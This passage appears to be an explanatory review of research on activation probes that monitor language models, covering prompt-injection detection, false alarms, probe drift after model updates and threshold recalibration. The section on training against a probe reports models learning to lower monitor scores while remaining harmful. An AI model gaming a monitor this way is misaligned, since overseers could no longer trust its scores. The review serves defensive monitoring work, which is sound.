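A probe that mainly detects alarming words will produce more false alarms whenever harmless users start using those words. Researchers can check for this by training a simple classifier on the text alone of the same examples. If this text-only baseline performs as well as the probe, the probe may only be detecting keywords.

Tsatsos's best baseline gives a weight to each sequence of three to five characters. On XSTest its AUC was 0.728 and the probes' were 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes detected much more than the wording. On OR-Bench the baseline scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The smallest margin, for Llama 3.1 8B, was 0.03, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Since neither the baseline nor the probes had trained on OR-Bench, the comparison suggests that part of the probes' advantage was specific to XSTest.

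### Prompt-injection probes and matched harmless cases

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. In many of its products, Anthropic uses probes to check the text that agents' tools return for such attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined how researchers usually train and test these probes. The study used six open models and a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

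The usual data compares moments just after an agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. These moments also differ in their position in the conversation and in the lengths of the texts, and a baseline that used only position and lengths reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with three matched harmless cases. The first was the same moment in the same task without the injection. The second kept the attack's formatting but replaced the malicious request with a harmless notice, such as a change to a meeting time. The third was a plain instruction to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then added examples of the first two kinds to a probe's training data and retrained it. The table gives the median share of each kind of case that the probes flagged at the default threshold, in applications they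 had seen during training.

| Harmless case | Standard probe | New classifier, usual data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Instruction to a human reader | 90% | 81% | 33% |

The last two columns use the same type of classifier, so most of the improvement came from the training data. There were also fewer false alarms on instructions to human readers, which the training data did not include.

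A stricter threshold can hide most of this problem. When Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard probe flagged only 22% of the harmless notices, and the retrained probe flagged 2%. The retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that gap came from the change of classifier, since the new classifier caught 91% even when trained on the usual data.

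In applications new to the probes, these 1% thresholds flagged between 1% and 7% of normal outputs for the retrained probe, depending on the model. Setting them on the new application's own traffic narrowed the range to between 1% and 3%, but the share of successful attacks caught fell from 82% to 74%. Even a threshold set on an application's own traffic can flag too many normal outputs if the sample is too narrow. For Gemma 4 31B, in familiar applications, a 1% threshold set on half of the user tasks flagged 16% of normal outputs in the other half.

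The performance of a text-only filter trained on the matched data depended more on which traffic was used to set its threshold. In new applications, the filter caught 87% of successful attacks when its threshold was set on the application's own traffic, but only 38% when the threshold came from the training applications. The retrained probe's main advantage over the text filter was therefore that its threshold carried over better to new applications.

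### When the model changes

Tsatsos also applied each probe, without retraining it, to two successors of the base model, a chat version and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Across four model families, the AUC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones had rotated by 17° to 35°. But a probe's score changes only when activations move along the direction of its weights, so much of the rotation may not affect the score.

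The threshold was less stable than the ranking. In the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 29% to 42% in the base models.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates change a probe's false positive rate. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases in two phases of nine. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight cases in the first phase. In the second, it at least doubled in two cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases.

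The phases used different kinds of updates and different prompt formats, so the study can't show which kind of update is riskier. The first phase also used raw text as input, which a live chat service would not normally do. Shire and Kim assumed that an operator would keep the old probe and threshold, but did not document a company that had done so.

An update can also damage the ranking itself. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four properties in two small models. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from similar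 safe ones.

Duan also compared how many harmful cases the probes caught at a 1% false positive rate. For harmfulness probes, the median change in AUC was only −0.024, but the share caught fell by 10 percentage points. An operator who resets the threshold after an update can therefore restore the false positive rate and still catch fewer harmful cases than before.

There is much less evidence for alarms based on sparse autoencoders. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used ten features as alarms, each meant to detect when a model was about to predict a particular name, and all ten had an AUC of 1.00. The test was easy because the name did not appear in the negative prompts, so a text search could have done as well.

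Research on reusing autoencoders after a model update gives some reason for caution. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost as well on the chat version, but that the same approach worked poorly for the first Gemma 2B. Galichin and colleagues found that features remained relevant after chat training but activated in different patterns. An old threshold on one of those features could therefore give a different error rate, even if the feature's label still fit.

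### Training a model against a probe

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training signal, for example by penalising a model when a harmfulness probe scores its replies highly. The model may become less harmful, or it may only learn to produce activations that score lower. In the second case, a low score no longer indicates a harmless reply as reliably as it did before training.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested both outcomes. The researchers started with two models that readily answered harmful requests. For each token in a reply with probe score s, the training penalty was

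max(0, 1 + s)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. Suppose harmful tokens score 3 and harmless ones −3. If training lowers every score by 5, they score −2 and −8. The penalty is now zero for both, although the gap between them is the same and the model may be as harmful as before.

With a fixed probe, the probe penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for both harmful and harmless replies fell until the average harmful reply scored below the threshold. A newly trained linear probe could still separate the two kinds of reply, with an AUC of 0.88 for one model and 0.90 for the other, about the same as before training.

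Training with a continually updated probe substantially reduced harmfulness. The same method raised a third model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. Newly trained probes still detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 (0.88 to 0.89 before training) and dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 (0.99 before training).

These results show that training against a probe for 30 to 50 steps need not remove the signal. However, recovering the signal required labelled examples and a new probe, so the results do not show that an old threshold still works. What the new score measures also needs checking. One trained model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and the new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A monitor that used the maximum token score might raise an alarm over the recipe.

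### Keeping a threshold up to date

The evidence supports resetting the threshold with every model release. The operator can keep a fixed collection of harmless prompts, score it with the new model and choose the threshold by rank again, without any new labels. In all nine cases from the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

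The new threshold is reliable only for traffic that resembles those prompts, so each product or other traffic source needs its own set of prompts. Unreviewed live traffic is a risky substitute because it contains attacks. Suppose an operator sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of all traffic, and attacks make up that 1%. If attacks double to 2% and the operator resets the threshold to flag the top 1% again, the monitor will miss half of them, even if it scores every attack above every harmless request.

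Tracking the distribution of scores can show when a threshold needs resetting. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. In the first phase, with probes at many layers, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. A general statistical test for any change in the distribution found more of these cases but cleared only 54% of the others, so it would often prompt unnecessary resets.

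Operators should track scores on stored prompts separately from scores on live traffic. The stored prompts never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the model or the monitor. If their scores are steady while live scores move, the traffic has changed. Operators then have to review a sample of live requests to find out whether the cause is a wave of attacks or a new group of harmless users.

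Harmless prompts can't reveal missed attacks, so the operator also needs labelled harmful ones. If the monitor catches fewer of them at the new threshold, the probe itself needs repair. Duan recommends checking probes after any fine-tuning and trying realignment first, which uses unlabelled prompts to map the new model's activations back to the old model's. This repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it, by Duan's AUC-based criteria. But when Shire and Kim used one common form of realignment, the false positive rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tested. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to reset its threshold.
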